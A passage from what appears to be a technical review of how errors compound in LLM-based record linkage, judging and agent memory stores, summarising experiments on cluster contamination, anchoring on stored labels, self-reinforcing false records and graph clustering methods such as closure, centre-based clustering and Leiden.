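For Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2-32B, the extra chances are enough to explain the whole rise at 16 members. The other three models also accepted companies that they would have rejected when shown any single member alone. Two of these three often made errors with high confidence. Qwen2.5-32B gave "yes" a probability above 99% for 11.3% of false candidates when it saw only the most similar member, and for 31.6% when it saw the whole cluster. A pipeline that sends only doubtful matches for a second check would accept these errors unchecked.

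Every cluster so far contained only correct records, so the rise in false matches does not depend on earlier errors. A pipeline that has linked 16 records correctly is more likely to get the next one wrong than it was after linking one.

### One wrong record lets in others

The contamination test measured compounding directly. Han and colleagues replaced a correct member of the cluster with a false candidate, the "intruder", then asked the model whether another record from the intruder's company belonged in the cluster. In the running example, an Ardwen Medical notice would replace one of four Ardwen Marine notices, and the model would then judge a second Ardwen Medical notice. The clean and contaminated clusters were the same size, so growth could not explain a difference in results. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted the second record, over 276 cases.

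| Model | 4 members, all correct | 4 members, one wrong | 16 members, all correct | 16 members, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 31.9% | 25.7% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.1% | 51.1% | 38.8% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.8% | 55.1% | 41.3% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.0% | 64.9% | 37.3% | 60.5% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 16.3% | 35.1% | 20.7% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-24B | 13.8% | 33.0% | 27.2% | 41.7% |

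One wrong record raised acceptance in every open model at both cluster sizes. In clusters of four, the rate roughly doubled in four of the six models. The effect was somewhat weaker in clusters of 16, but one wrong record still added 9 to 23 points.

The evidence for the closed models is weaker. Acceptance rose from 7.5% to 14.2% for Haiku 5.5 and from 13.2% to 24.5% for Sonnet 5 with reasoning. Without reasoning, Sonnet 5 rose from 11.3% to 17.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

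The models' error followed from the prompt, which told them that every listed record belonged to one company. If that had been true, the second record would have belonged there too. Better reading of the prompt would not fix this and could make it worse, because a model that is good at recognising the misplaced record's company will also be good at matching that company's other records to the wrong cluster.

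In Gui and Shen's analysis, a false merge damages only the two entities it joins. The contamination test is consistent with that, but it measured only records from the wrong member's own company. It did not check whether a wrong member also makes a cluster more likely to accept records from third companies. In a running pipeline, each false merge also makes the cluster larger, and the effect of cluster size does extend to other companies with similar names.

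### Where the effect appears and where it doesn't

The effect of cluster size persisted through most changes to the French experiment. With street addresses added, the rise was still 15.4 to 35.3 points. Across three rewordings of the prompt, the rise was significant in 16 of 18 combinations of model and wording, and the two exceptions involved models that accepted almost nothing at any cluster size. The rise also appeared when the model could choose either of two candidate clusters or "none".

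The rise in false matches disappeared on a second dataset of Czech and Bulgarian contract notices, which covered 102 companies and gave full addresses. Going from one member to 16 changed the false match rate by between −9.3 and +2.0 points. A single record there usually identifies the company, so extra members had little to add. With one member, recall was already 77% to 99%, compared with 3% to 42% on the French data. Name similarity doesn't seem to explain the difference, although the false candidates in the second dataset had less similar names. When Han and colleagues kept only candidates with closely similar names, the false match rate still rose only on the French data. In that comparison, which left only 60 candidates, the rate on the Czech and Bulgarian data was already above 40% with one member, so the lack of a rise doesn't mean the matcher was safe.

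Contamination still caused further errors in 11 of 12 comparisons on the Czech and Bulgarian notices. For Qwen2.5-32B with four members, one wrong record raised acceptance of the intruder's second record from 2.4% to 67.5%, a much larger increase than on the French data. Detailed addresses probably explain both figures, since they make it easy to reject an unrelated record and to recognise one that matches a record already in the cluster. Good data therefore made a first false merge less likely, but made further errors more likely once it had happened.

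The models made the opposite error when they had to sort a whole set of records into groups, the method proposed in *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models*. As the set grew, the false match rate fell by up to 39.5 points, but recall also fell because the models more often left the new record out of the right group. The paper that proposed the method had also found that accuracy dropped once a set exceeded 9 or 10 records. A pipeline built this way is likely to produce false splits as its clusters grow.

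All the French results concern large companies. The 266 companies in the experiment account for about 5% of the supplier records with a valid registry number, and 88% of the companies in the database have only one record, so most clusters never reach the sizes tested. But these 266 won nearly 10% of the contract lots, so a false merge among them could distort statistics on market concentration.

### Why a single accuracy score hides the shift

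Researchers usually compare matchers by F1, the version of the F-measure that weights precision and recall equally:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

When recall is low, almost anything that raises it improves F1, even if many of the new matches are wrong. Han and colleagues had the models link a stream of 2,572 easily confused records, once with the whole cluster in the prompt (up to 16 records) and once with each member judged separately, keeping the highest score. Qwen2.5-14B gave these results:

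| What the model saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member separately | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The whole cluster | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Showing the whole cluster gives a much higher F1 score than judging its members separately, but it also adds nearly three times as many wrong pairs. For every 100 true pairs in the data, judging members separately finds 26 and adds about 11 wrong pairs, while showing the whole cluster finds 45 and adds about 29.

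F1 also averages over clusters of every size, so it doesn't show that the same 50% threshold is strict for a new cluster and lenient for an old one. Precision does not always fall. For Qwen2.5-32B, it stayed at about 0.75 while recall more than doubled, compared with showing only the first member. Han and colleagues found that a threshold set on labelled data kept most of the benefit, but auditing clusters afterwards did not help.

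### Rechecking an answer with the old one in view

A model that matches records to a cluster sees its earlier decisions indirectly, since every record in the cluster is there because of an earlier match. Other pipelines show the model the decision itself, for instance by asking it to review a stored class.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether seeing an earlier label affects a model's judgment. They used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three compliance classes. An older classifier had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages afresh, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the old label. Telling it that this was a second attempt, without showing the label, made almost no difference. The prompt with the label also included an attempt number, so the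 comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the label's effect.

A wrong label could also make a reviewer change a correct judgement. Kapetanovic and colleagues took the messages that the classifier had labelled correctly and replaced each label with a wrong one. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without seeing any label, but it switched to the wrong label for 17 of them (10.2%). A reviewer that sees the stored answer is therefore worse at catching errors and makes some new ones.

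Models also change their own answers less often when they can see them. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitude of cities and then asked again, often with advice from an invented second model. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid the first answer and 13.1% when the prompt showed it. With the answer visible and no advice, it never changed. Asking a matcher "are you sure?" with its decision in the prompt is therefore a weak check, whether or not the decision is correct.

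### Verdicts on other cases

Stored verdicts can also affect decisions about new cases. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models borderline requests for refunds and similar claims, along with written rules and three closely similar past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions on the past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. In one example, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The model approved the request in none of six runs with one set of recorded decisions and in all six with the other.

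The effect was smaller in Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and Yao and colleagues found no pull towards the labels in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. They had selected requests on which DeepSeek was undecided, so the figures overstate the effect on ordinary requests. Stronger models may be less open to this influence, but Sonnet 5's behaviour on French suppliers suggests that the same can't be assumed for matching.

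A further test more closely resembled a working store, with a keyword search choosing the past cases from 780 stored ones. Reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's new decisions 24.9 points towards the reversed labels, or 15.6 points when the store held no close copies of the request. Opus 5.5 and Sol again showed no detectable shift.

The effect of the labels on DeepSeek depended heavily on how closely the three past cases resembled the new request. It fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, which is too small to distinguish from zero, when the cases were close copies of a different request under the same policy. Record matching gets little protection from this, because blocking selects the stored records most like the new one.

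Verdicts on loosely related items have a weaker effect. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models answer yes/no questions about code, comments or meals after a run of questions and answers in the same conversation. This history moved the answers by about five points on average, and about 13 points on questions where the model had wavered without it. Fifty earlier answers had no more effect than five.

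The direction of that shift is unclear. Temkit concludes that any history, even a balanced one, pushes models towards "no". But by the paper's own formula, the reported figures mean "no" became less common, and in the two models whose token probabilities Temkit measured, every type of history made "yes" more likely. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the study is stronger evidence that history affects models' answers than that it makes models stricter.

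Other judges' verdicts may have an influence too, but the evidence is harder to interpret. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), judges saw invented verdicts from six peers, drawn at random and accompanied by empty justifications. Of the verdicts that judges then changed, 89.5% moved towards the displayed majority. But each invented verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so almost every majority was for "correct", and a general drift towards that answer would produce a similar figure.

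### Warnings, and leaving the verdict out

Telling the model to ignore earlier verdicts gives uneven results. Yao and colleagues told DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria. This cut the effect of the labels from 39.0 points to 21.8, while a blunter instruction not to rely on past decisions cut it only to 29.1. In the compliance task of Kapetanovic and colleagues, a warning reduced the estimated loss of accuracy to zero, but when GPT-4.1 scored a text from 0 to 5 in a separate task, the same approach did not change the effect of an earlier low score. Han and colleagues asked matchers to look for signs of a different company before answering, which helped Qwen2.5-14B but raised the false match rate of Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2-32B.

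Removing the old verdict from the prompt is more dependable when a model rechecks a single stored fact, but it is not enough when the prompt still contains other cases. When Yao and colleagues removed the labels from past cases, all six Claude and GPT models were 13 to 41 points less likely to approve a new request after cases that deserved approval than after cases that deserved denial. A borderline request probably looks weaker beside strong ones. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) found a similar effect, with models giving moderately relevant documents lower scores after highly relevant documents than after irrelevant ones.

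## Controlled experiments on stores that an agent writes and then reads

In the experiments on matchers and reviewers, the researchers chose the store's contents and measured single decisions. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen and colleagues instead let a model fill the store, so each answer could become evidence for later ones.

Each store concerned one invented fact, such as the third-quarter revenue of a company called Palgrove Dynamics. In that store, the true figure was 28.35 million and the false one 28.36 million. Each store began with ten records, of which either one or nine were false. At each step, the program drew eight records at random, asked the model the question and added the answer to the store as a new record. It never deleted anything, so after 150 steps the store held 160 records. The prompt contained no warning about errors. The tests used five open models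 with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The answers could not have been in their training data because the companies don't exist.

### One step of the loop

The copy function is the chance that a model gives a false answer when a given share of the records it retrieves are false. Chen and colleagues measured it by counting answers during the runs. These figures come from 220 runs on 44 topics, all starting with nine false records out of ten:

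| False records among the eight | Gemma 3 27B | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | no data |
| 2 | 5% | 6% | 13% | 4% | 31% |
| 4 | 3% | 21% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| 6 | 10% | 52% | 59% | 71% | 88% |
| 7 | 93% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen3 8B rarely saw a mostly true selection, and its figure of 31% rests on only 16 answers.

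Averaging the copy function over all the draws the store could produce gives the copy probability, which is the chance that the next answer is false. The drift equation is the earlier formula for a growing store, with the copy probability in place of the straight line *e* + *b*·*f*:

change in *f* = (copy probability − *f*)/*n*

where *f* is again the false share of the store and *n* is the number of records including the new one. The false share tends to rise when the copy probability is above *f* and to fall when it is below.

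At the first step, Gemma's store holds nine false records and one true one. In 80% of the possible draws, Gemma reads the true record and seven false ones. In the other 20%, it reads eight false records. The copy probability is therefore 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.944, and the average change in the false share is (0.944 − 0.9)/11, or +0.004.

That tiny average combines two different steps. A false answer raises *f* from 0.900 to 0.909, while a true answer lowers it to 0.818, which is nine times as far. The copy probability then stays at about 0.95 after a false first answer but drops to about 0.51 after a true one, because most draws now include both true records.

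Two of Gemma's runs, on different invented companies, each had seven false records in the first draw but ended very differently. In one, Gemma answered correctly, went on to give 148 correct answers out of 150, and left the store 6.9% false. In the other, it gave the false figure, never gave the true one, and left the store 99.4% false.

### Mostly clean or mostly false

Chen and colleagues call a run "captured" if most of its records are false at the end and "escaped" if most are true. Of the first 15 runs that started 90% false, eight escaped, ending between 7% and 31% false. The other seven ended between 51% and 99% false, and four of them had only one or two true records left out of 160. The run at 51% counts as captured, but its share of false records was still falling when the experiment stopped.

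Repeating the experiment on 44 new topics gave 220 more runs. Eight of them (3.6%) ended with a share between 31% and 51%, a range where no earlier run had ended. If final shares were spread evenly, 20.6% of runs would be expected to end there. The average final share was 79%, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of it. The median of 98% was a much better summary, because 68% of runs ended within ten points of it.

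Chen and colleagues tested whether having two possible answers is enough to produce two outcomes, whatever the model does. They replaced the model with a program that gave the false answer 30% of the time regardless of what it retrieved. In that test, 113 of 300 runs ended between 35% and 50% false, so having two possible answers does not by itself prevent intermediate outcomes.

They also replaced each model with its own copy function and simulated the loop. The simulated share of captured runs was within nine percentage points of the real share for all five models. For Gemma, the simulated share was 61% and the real share was 68%. A copy function measured on only three topics did much worse, predicting 8.5% for Gemma. When they measured the function on half of the 44 topics and used it to predict the other half, the average error was 7 to 8 points.

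### Explanations that failed

Several of the paper's early claims did not hold in the larger sample. The early runs split almost evenly, with eight escaped and seven captured, but the larger sample had 39 escaped and 173 captured. Chen and colleagues withdrew the suggestion that the two outcomes were about equally common.

They also withdrew their explanation of why runs settle so early. After two steps, whether the false share was above or below its starting value predicted the outcome in 12 of the 15 original runs, and waiting until step 30 did not improve the prediction. They had first attributed this to the *n* in the drift equation, since each record moves the share further in a small store than in a large one. But from step *t* onwards the share can move by up to about ln(160/(10 + *t*)), which doesn't fall below 1 until step 49. Until then the share can reach either end of its range,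 so the shrinking effect of each record can't explain why the outcome was predictable at step 2.

Every run that drew eight records that all agreed later drew a mixed set, which contradicts a second idea, that a run settles after such a draw. Increasing the store's starting size from 10 to 80 records reduced the spread of outcomes by a factor of only 1.07, compared with a third prediction of 2.83.

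Another result is hard to reconcile with the copy function itself. Gemma's runs ended with mostly false records 50% of the time (10 of 20 runs) when one of the ten starting records was false, 70% with three, 75% with five and 68% with nine. Yet according to the table, Gemma gives a false answer at most about 10% of the time when fewer than seven of the eight records are false, so capture should almost never happen in runs that start with one false record.

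The most likely reason is that the copy function combines topics that behave differently. In the 220 runs, the topic accounted for 58% of the variation in outcomes and the model for only 6%. A model shown both figures may tend to pick the false one on some topics and the true one on others, perhaps because of something as trivial as the digits. Stores on the first kind of topic would then fill with false records almost regardless of how many they started with, while stores on the second kind would lose theirs. Draws with few false records would come mostly from the second kind, which would make the measured copy function steeper than that of any single topic. This would also fit the early settling and the spread that didn't shrink.

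That is a conjecture, since Chen and colleagues do not explain the link between successive answers. If it is right, the two outcomes are real, but they depend less on false records leading to more false records than the copy function implies.

### Facts the model already knows

When a fact is invented, a model has only the store to rely on, so it is reasonable to follow nine records against one. A more capable model therefore has no particular reason to reject a false majority. Chen and colleagues predicted that fewer than half of the runs with larger commercial models would end with a mostly false store. In runs that began with 90% false stores, the store ended mostly false in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 14 of 20 with GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced both, but the problem does not obviously depend on a model's ability.

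Models repeat a planted error less often when they already know the correct answer well. Chen and colleagues took 36 facts about capital cities from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and planted another real capital as the false answer to each. When all eight retrieved records gave the wrong capital, models repeated it 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. With invented facts, they repeated the false answer every time.

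Two of the models, Granite and Ministral, then ran the full loop on these facts. From stores that began 90% false, 61 of 360 runs (17%) ended mostly false, compared with 76% of the same models' runs on invented facts. Knowledge bases are often built to record things that models don't know, such as the suppliers on small public contracts, so the invented facts may be the closer comparison for many entries.

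The drift equation simplifies when a store has few errors. If *f* is small, a draw of eight records contains one false record with probability about 8*f* and rarely contains more. The copy probability is then about 8*f* times the chance that the model copies a lone false record, so it exceeds *f* only if that chance is above 1/8.

This rule gave the right direction in 353 of 360 runs on real capitals that started with a false share of 10%. The test is weaker than this count suggests, because the chance of copying a lone record came from the same run whose direction it predicted. The false share also fell in most runs. Only 19 ended mostly false, so always predicting a fall could have been right as many as 341 times.

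### How the agent finds its records

Most real agents rank stored records by similarity to the question instead of drawing them at random, and the choice of method affected the results more than anything else about the set-up. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on two models, with ten topics each, after adding 90 records about other subjects to the store. The table shows how often runs ended mostly false.

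| How the program chose eight records | Starting 10% false | Starting 90% false |
|---|---|---|
| At random from those on the topic | 53% | 93% |
| By similarity to the question | 3% | 100% |
| By similarity, one record per distinct answer | 90% | 83% |

Ranking by similarity cut the capture rate by 50 percentage points when the store started mostly true. The question about revenue doesn't contain a figure, so similarity can't separate a record containing 28.35 from one containing 28.36. In a preliminary test, the ranking returned the same eight records at 59 steps in a row. An agent that keeps rereading the same records hardly sees its new answers, so those answers have little effect on later ones. The outcome then depends mainly on which of the original records it rereads.

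A further test fixed some of the eight places and filled the rest at random. The share of runs ending mostly false was 45% with no fixed places, 35% with two, 15% with four, 20% with six and 0% with all eight. The rise between four and six places is a difference of one run out of 20.

All the earlier figures therefore apply only to random retrieval. With a fixed ranking, the danger is lower than those figures indicate if the store is mostly true, and slightly higher if it is mostly false. Chen and colleagues also got mixed results from four safeguards they tried on the randomly sampled store, including a consistency gate and provenance marks.

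### Agents that imitate their past work

Many agents store whole attempts at past tasks and use them as worked examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One answers questions about health records by writing code, one plans short driving paths, and one identifies attacks in network traffic.

They found that the more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. The correlation alone proves little, because similar tasks usually have similar right answers. The comparison of four storage policies says more:

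| What the agent added to its memory | Health records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored every attempt did worse than agents that stored nothing new, although the difference for network attacks was negligible. The starting memory partly explains this, since the driving agent began with 180 correct examples and then diluted them with its own attempts. Storing only the attempts that a language model approved nearly doubled the health agent's accuracy, but the driving agent did worse this way than when it stored nothing new.

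These policies differ in how many examples and how many errors they store. To isolate the effect of the errors, Xiong and colleagues built an error-free version of each policy for the driving agent. Each version retrieved the same past tasks but showed the correct driving path instead of the agent's own.

Under every policy, the agent did worse from the start with its own stored paths than with the correct ones. The gap widened when the agent stored every path or only the paths a language model approved. When it stored only paths that passed a check against the right answer, the gap narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the correct ones. Perhaps a model can imitate its own acceptable paths more easily.

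The widening gap is the best evidence of compounding in this study, because both versions retrieved the same tasks. It doesn't prove that the stored paths were getting worse, because an agent also finds closer matches in a larger memory and follows them more faithfully, so a constant share of bad examples could do increasing harm. In a separate test, Xiong and colleagues added random noise to a fixed starting memory. Performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks even though the agent added nothing to the memory, which shows that it copied errors directly, without a feedback loop.

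The quality of the evaluator also mattered for deletion. Removing examples that had led to poor results raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when the evaluator knew the right answers. When the evaluator was a language model, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

### Rules, rewritten summaries and replaced entries

Later work has looked at memories that hold something other than raw records. *More Memory, Worse Agents*, by Wang and colleagues, compared agents that stored records of past attempts with agents that stored rules inferred from those records, using three models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. On average, agents succeeded 53.5% of the time with stored records, 49.0% with stored rules and 49.3% with both.

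The best design, which averaged 59.9%, kept the records, wrote new guidance for a task when that looked useful, and discarded the guidance afterwards. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that stored the guidance for reuse, and it scored lower in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. The stored guidance wasn't necessarily false, since advice that suits one task can hurt performance on another. For a knowledge base, the equivalent of the best design would be to store the claims in the sources and recompute conclusions when a query needs them.

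Some agents keep a running summary and rewrite it after every action. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) followed individual claims through one such run and found that some false claims persisted after the agent had observed evidence against them. A single run can't show how often this happens. Choi and colleagues also point out that a summary can lose errors by losing information, so a test also has to count the true facts that survive.

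If an agent can replace entries, the mathematics changes. *RoMeRL* (2026) considers a memory with a fixed set of entries. Suppose that at each step a correct entry becomes wrong with a probability of at most *c*, and a wrong entry becomes correct with a probability of at least *r*. The share of wrong entries then settles at no more than

*c*/(*c* + *r*).

With *c* at 1% and *r* at 4%, the limit is 20%. Unlike Chen's store, such a memory has a predictable long-run level of error. But if existing errors make new ones more likely, *c* must be set to the highest rate the memory ever reaches, and the limit may then be too loose to be useful.

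### From single facts to a structured knowledge base

The agent in Chen's experiment had no source except its own store. A pipeline that builds a knowledge base usually reads a new document at each step, which gives it evidence about the right answer. In Han and colleagues' contamination test, where the model judged a new record, one wrong cluster member made false acceptances more likely but not certain. A pipeline with fresh evidence should therefore have weaker feedback than Chen's closed loop. The closest match to Chen's design is an agent that fills gaps by querying its own knowledge base and stores the answers as new facts.

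How a store handles duplicates also matters. Chen's store kept repeated records, so a hundred copies of a false figure could outweigh one true record. A knowledge base normally stores a triple once, however many times the pipeline extracts it. If it also keeps conflicting values side by side, it most closely resembles the experimental condition that showed one record per distinct answer. In that condition, 90% of the runs that started with a mostly true store ended with a mostly false one. This result should be treated with caution because it covers only two models and the program filled the empty places with records on other subjects. Still, removing duplicates removes a majority that might have favoured the truth.

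Many relations allow only one value, such as a company's registered town. If the pipeline wrongly replaces Hull with Leeds, the correct value is lost unless the system keeps a history. A store that never deletes still holds it. Chen and colleagues tested stores that were at least half false and found that the correct answer appeared in at least one of eight fresh draws more often than in a single draw, by 38 percentage points on average. Overwriting removes the chance of finding the correct value by drawing again. An agent that consults only the stored town would be in the same position as a model whose eight records all agree on a falsehood, and when the facts were invented, every model in that position repeated the falsehood.

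Neither Chen's experiment nor Xiong's tracked whether an error in one fact caused errors in others, so the results may understate how far an error spreads through an ontology's rules. The experiments also left out the consistency checks that linked facts make possible. Xiong's agents are closer to a pipeline that uses accepted statements as examples for its next extraction, though a driving path can be slightly wrong in a way that a triple can't.

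The result most likely to carry over is that agreement between records can be misleading when the agent wrote most of them itself. In Gemma's captured run, 155 of the 160 records gave the same false figure. A majority vote would have accepted that figure, even though Gemma had written 146 of those records.

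## Record-linkage pipelines compared on whole datasets

A matcher that compares records two at a time produces scored links that often contradict one another. The pipeline must then turn these links into clusters, usually by applying transitive closure to every link above a threshold. Much of the literature calls these clusters connected components.

*Entity Resolution in Practice*, a July 2026 study from Walmart, illustrates the danger with three restaurant records:

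| Record | Name | Phone | Address | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Sakura Sushi | 503-0147 | 42 Oak St | Portland |
| R2 | Sakura Sushi | – | – | – |
| R3 | Sakura Sushi | 206-9283 | 8 Elm Ave | Seattle |

The matcher scores R1 and R2 at 0.91 and R2 and R3 at 0.88, high enough to link both pairs. It never compares R1 with R3, which differ in phone, address and city, but transitive closure still puts all three records in one cluster and merges two restaurants into one business.

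The second link is wrong because R2 belongs to Portland, but nothing in the record shows that. A record with only a name has no other field that could conflict, so it resembles every record with the same name. The Walmart pipeline requires a higher score to link records that share few filled-in fields. On a music dataset, this raised purity (the share of records that belong to the main entity in their cluster) from 77.7% to 86.1%.

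### Closure, centres and verified merging

Centre-based clustering stops errors from spreading along chains of linked records. In the usual version, the program goes through the links from strongest to weakest, makes the first record it meets the centre of a cluster, and adds only records that link directly to that centre. However, this method splits entities whose records don't all resemble one centre.

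Verified merging tries to recover those splits. It starts from small clusters formed by direct links and finds pairs with at least one link between them. For each pair, it picks up to three typical records from each cluster and runs the matcher on every pairing across the two, at most nine comparisons. A single rejection blocks the merge. In the restaurant example, this adds the missing comparison between R1 and R3, which keeps the two businesses apart.

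The study compared the methods on six public datasets. Each cell gives F1, with precision in brackets:

| Dataset | Records | Centre-based | Closure | Verified merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 864 | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) |
| Cora (citations) | 1,879 | 0.321 (0.986) | 0.885 (0.914) | 0.876 (0.994) |
| Geographic settlements | 3,054 | 0.889 (0.994) | 0.771 (0.720) | 0.972 (0.989) |
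| DBLP-Scholar (citations) | 66,879 | 0.424 (0.411) | 0.371 (0.312) | 0.477 (0.444) |
| MusicBrainz (music) | 193,750 | 0.540 (0.509) | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.277 (0.229) |
| NCV (voter records) | 5,000,000 | 0.667 (0.500) | 0.002 (0.001) | 0.667 (0.500) |

Transitive closure did no harm on the Restaurants dataset, where most businesses have only one record. It helped greatly on Cora, where citations of the same paper vary so much that centre-based clustering found only about 19% of the true pairs. On the settlements dataset it chained together different places with similar details, and it performed very poorly on the two largest datasets.

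Merging about 55,000 records, or 1% of NCV, into a single cluster could be enough to give closure a score of 0.002. The dataset has at least 1.5 million true pairs. If closure found them all, a precision of 0.001 would mean about 1.5 billion pairs in its output, and one cluster of that size contains that many. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of a cluster's size, one bad cluster can outweigh millions of good ones in the score.

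The table doesn't support the study's rule of thumb that closure is safe when precision before closure is above 0.9 and creates giant clusters when it is below 0.5. Closure did damage on the settlements, where that precision was 0.994, but did little on DBLP-Scholar, where it was 0.411. Both collapses happened when it was about 0.5. The matcher's test score didn't predict poor clustering either. The best matcher for NCV had an F1 of 0.993 on held-out records, yet even centre-based clustering had a precision of only 0.5, and the study doesn't explain why.

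Verified merging had the best or joint-best F1 on four of the six datasets. It relies on the same matcher to check the merges, so it doesn't correct for a bad one. On MusicBrainz it scored about half as high as centre-based clustering.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the clustering step. On the settlements, the figures imply that closure found 83% of true pairs and verified merging found 96%. Given the same links, closure joins every pair that verified merging can join, so the methods must have run with different settings or links. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences, such as the one on Cora, may not mean much.

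### Using the links around a link

Community detection methods, long used in other fields, find dense groups in a network. In *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) compared eleven algorithms on four datasets: several community detection methods, closure, and older record-linkage methods. Three of the datasets are synthetic, and the fourth contains 6.9 million records from South Africa's national database of HIV laboratory tests, where about 85% of records lack a unique identifier.

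They measured accuracy by comparing each record with one reference record from its cluster, so a misplaced record counts once regardless of the cluster's size. On this measure, the hypothetical cluster of 55,000 above would lower precision by only a few percentage points. Linkage error is 1 minus the F-score.

No clustering method can remove the part of that error that blocking causes. If blocking never pairs "Salomea Skłodowska" with "Marie Curie", the clustering method has no link between them to use. Lauren and colleagues therefore calculated the score that perfect clustering would reach after blocking, and measured how much of the gap between closure's score and this maximum each method recovered. On the Historical 50K dataset, closure scored 87.4%, the Leiden algorithm scored 93.1% and the maximum was 96.1%, so Leiden recovered 66% of the gap. It reduced total linkage error, including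 the part caused by blocking, by 45%.

| Dataset | Records | People | Leiden | Label propagation | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEBRL3 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 47% | 27% | 43% |
| Historical 50K | 50,000 | 5,156 | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Synthetic 7M | 7 million | 796,504 | 50% | 48% | 26% |
| HIV laboratory records | 6.9 million | unknown | 37% | 29% | 16% |

For each dataset, the table gives the better of two versions of Leiden. All the figures include an adaptation that removes weak links before clustering and then joins clusters connected by a very strong link. Without it, label propagation closed only 7% of the gap on the HIV records. Centre-based clustering without it did worse than closure on all four datasets, with an F-score of 65.2% on Synthetic 7M against 93.8% for closure. The gains in the last column therefore depend on the joining step, which closely resembles closure applied only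 to the strongest links.

In label propagation, each record starts with its own label and repeatedly adopts the one most common among its neighbours, with stronger links counting for more. Leiden moves records between clusters to maximise a total score. In one version, every pair of records in the same cluster adds

link score − *γ*

to the total, where an unlinked pair has a link score of 0 and *γ* is a constant that the user sets. With *γ* at 0.12, the best value for Synthetic 7M, suppose a single link of 0.88 connects two clusters of four records each. Merging them would add 16 pairs and change the total by 0.88 − 16 × 0.12 = −1.04, so Leiden keeps them apart.

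Leiden would make the same false merge of the sushi restaurants as closure. By the same formula, adding R3 to a cluster of R1 and R2 brings in two pairs and changes the total by 0.88 − 2 × 0.12 = +0.64. A single link of 0.88 is enough to join any two clusters with up to seven pairs between them. The formula also treats a pair that the matcher firmly rejected the same as one it never compared, whereas verified merging checks for rejections. Leiden best protects large, dense clusters, and a new knowledge base has few of those.

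In a 2009 comparison that Lauren and colleagues cite, Hassanzadeh and colleagues singled out centre-based clustering, its variant merge-centre, and Markov clustering, which simulates random walks along the links. Markov clustering also did well on Lauren and colleagues' two smaller datasets, but it took about 30 seconds on 50,000 records, compared with 0.7 seconds for Leiden, and they have no results for it on the larger datasets. Merge-centre was not notably better than closure. It joins two clusters whenever a record in one links directly to the centre of the other, so a single wrong link can still merge them.

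Language models can also take part in the clustering. Wang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution*, combine label propagation with a limited number of model queries about the records whose labels are least certain. The answers change the links used in the next round of propagation. Records can therefore switch clusters until the process ends, and the system can find matches that a fixed blocking step would have lost. In their tests on eight benchmarks, it was more accurate than pipelines with separate steps.

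### Why removing links can mean fewer missed matches

In Lauren and colleagues' results, most of the gain was in recall, although a method that refuses some merges might be expected to miss more true matches. On Historical 50K, Leiden raised recall from 81.5% to 91.2%, close to the ceiling of 92.5%, and precision from 94.3% to 95.2%.

The threshold explains the difference. Lauren and colleagues chose the best setting for each method, and closure did best on this dataset with a match probability threshold of 0.93, which discards even a link with a 90% chance of being right. Closure has to be this strict because any wrong link above the threshold joins two whole clusters, so it loses every true match that scores below the threshold. Leiden can use links with a probability as low as 0.05, because a weak link between two dense clusters usually isn't enough to merge them. A weak link inside a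 dense group, or between two otherwise isolated records, can still bring a true match into the cluster.

The threshold may also explain why closure performed so differently in the two studies. With a threshold of 0.97, closure reached an F-score of 93.8% on 7 million records, whereas it collapsed on NCV. Different data and scoring account for some of the contrast. Even so, closure can work on millions of records, and a pipeline that changes its clustering method should also reset its threshold.

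### Merged records and linked decisions

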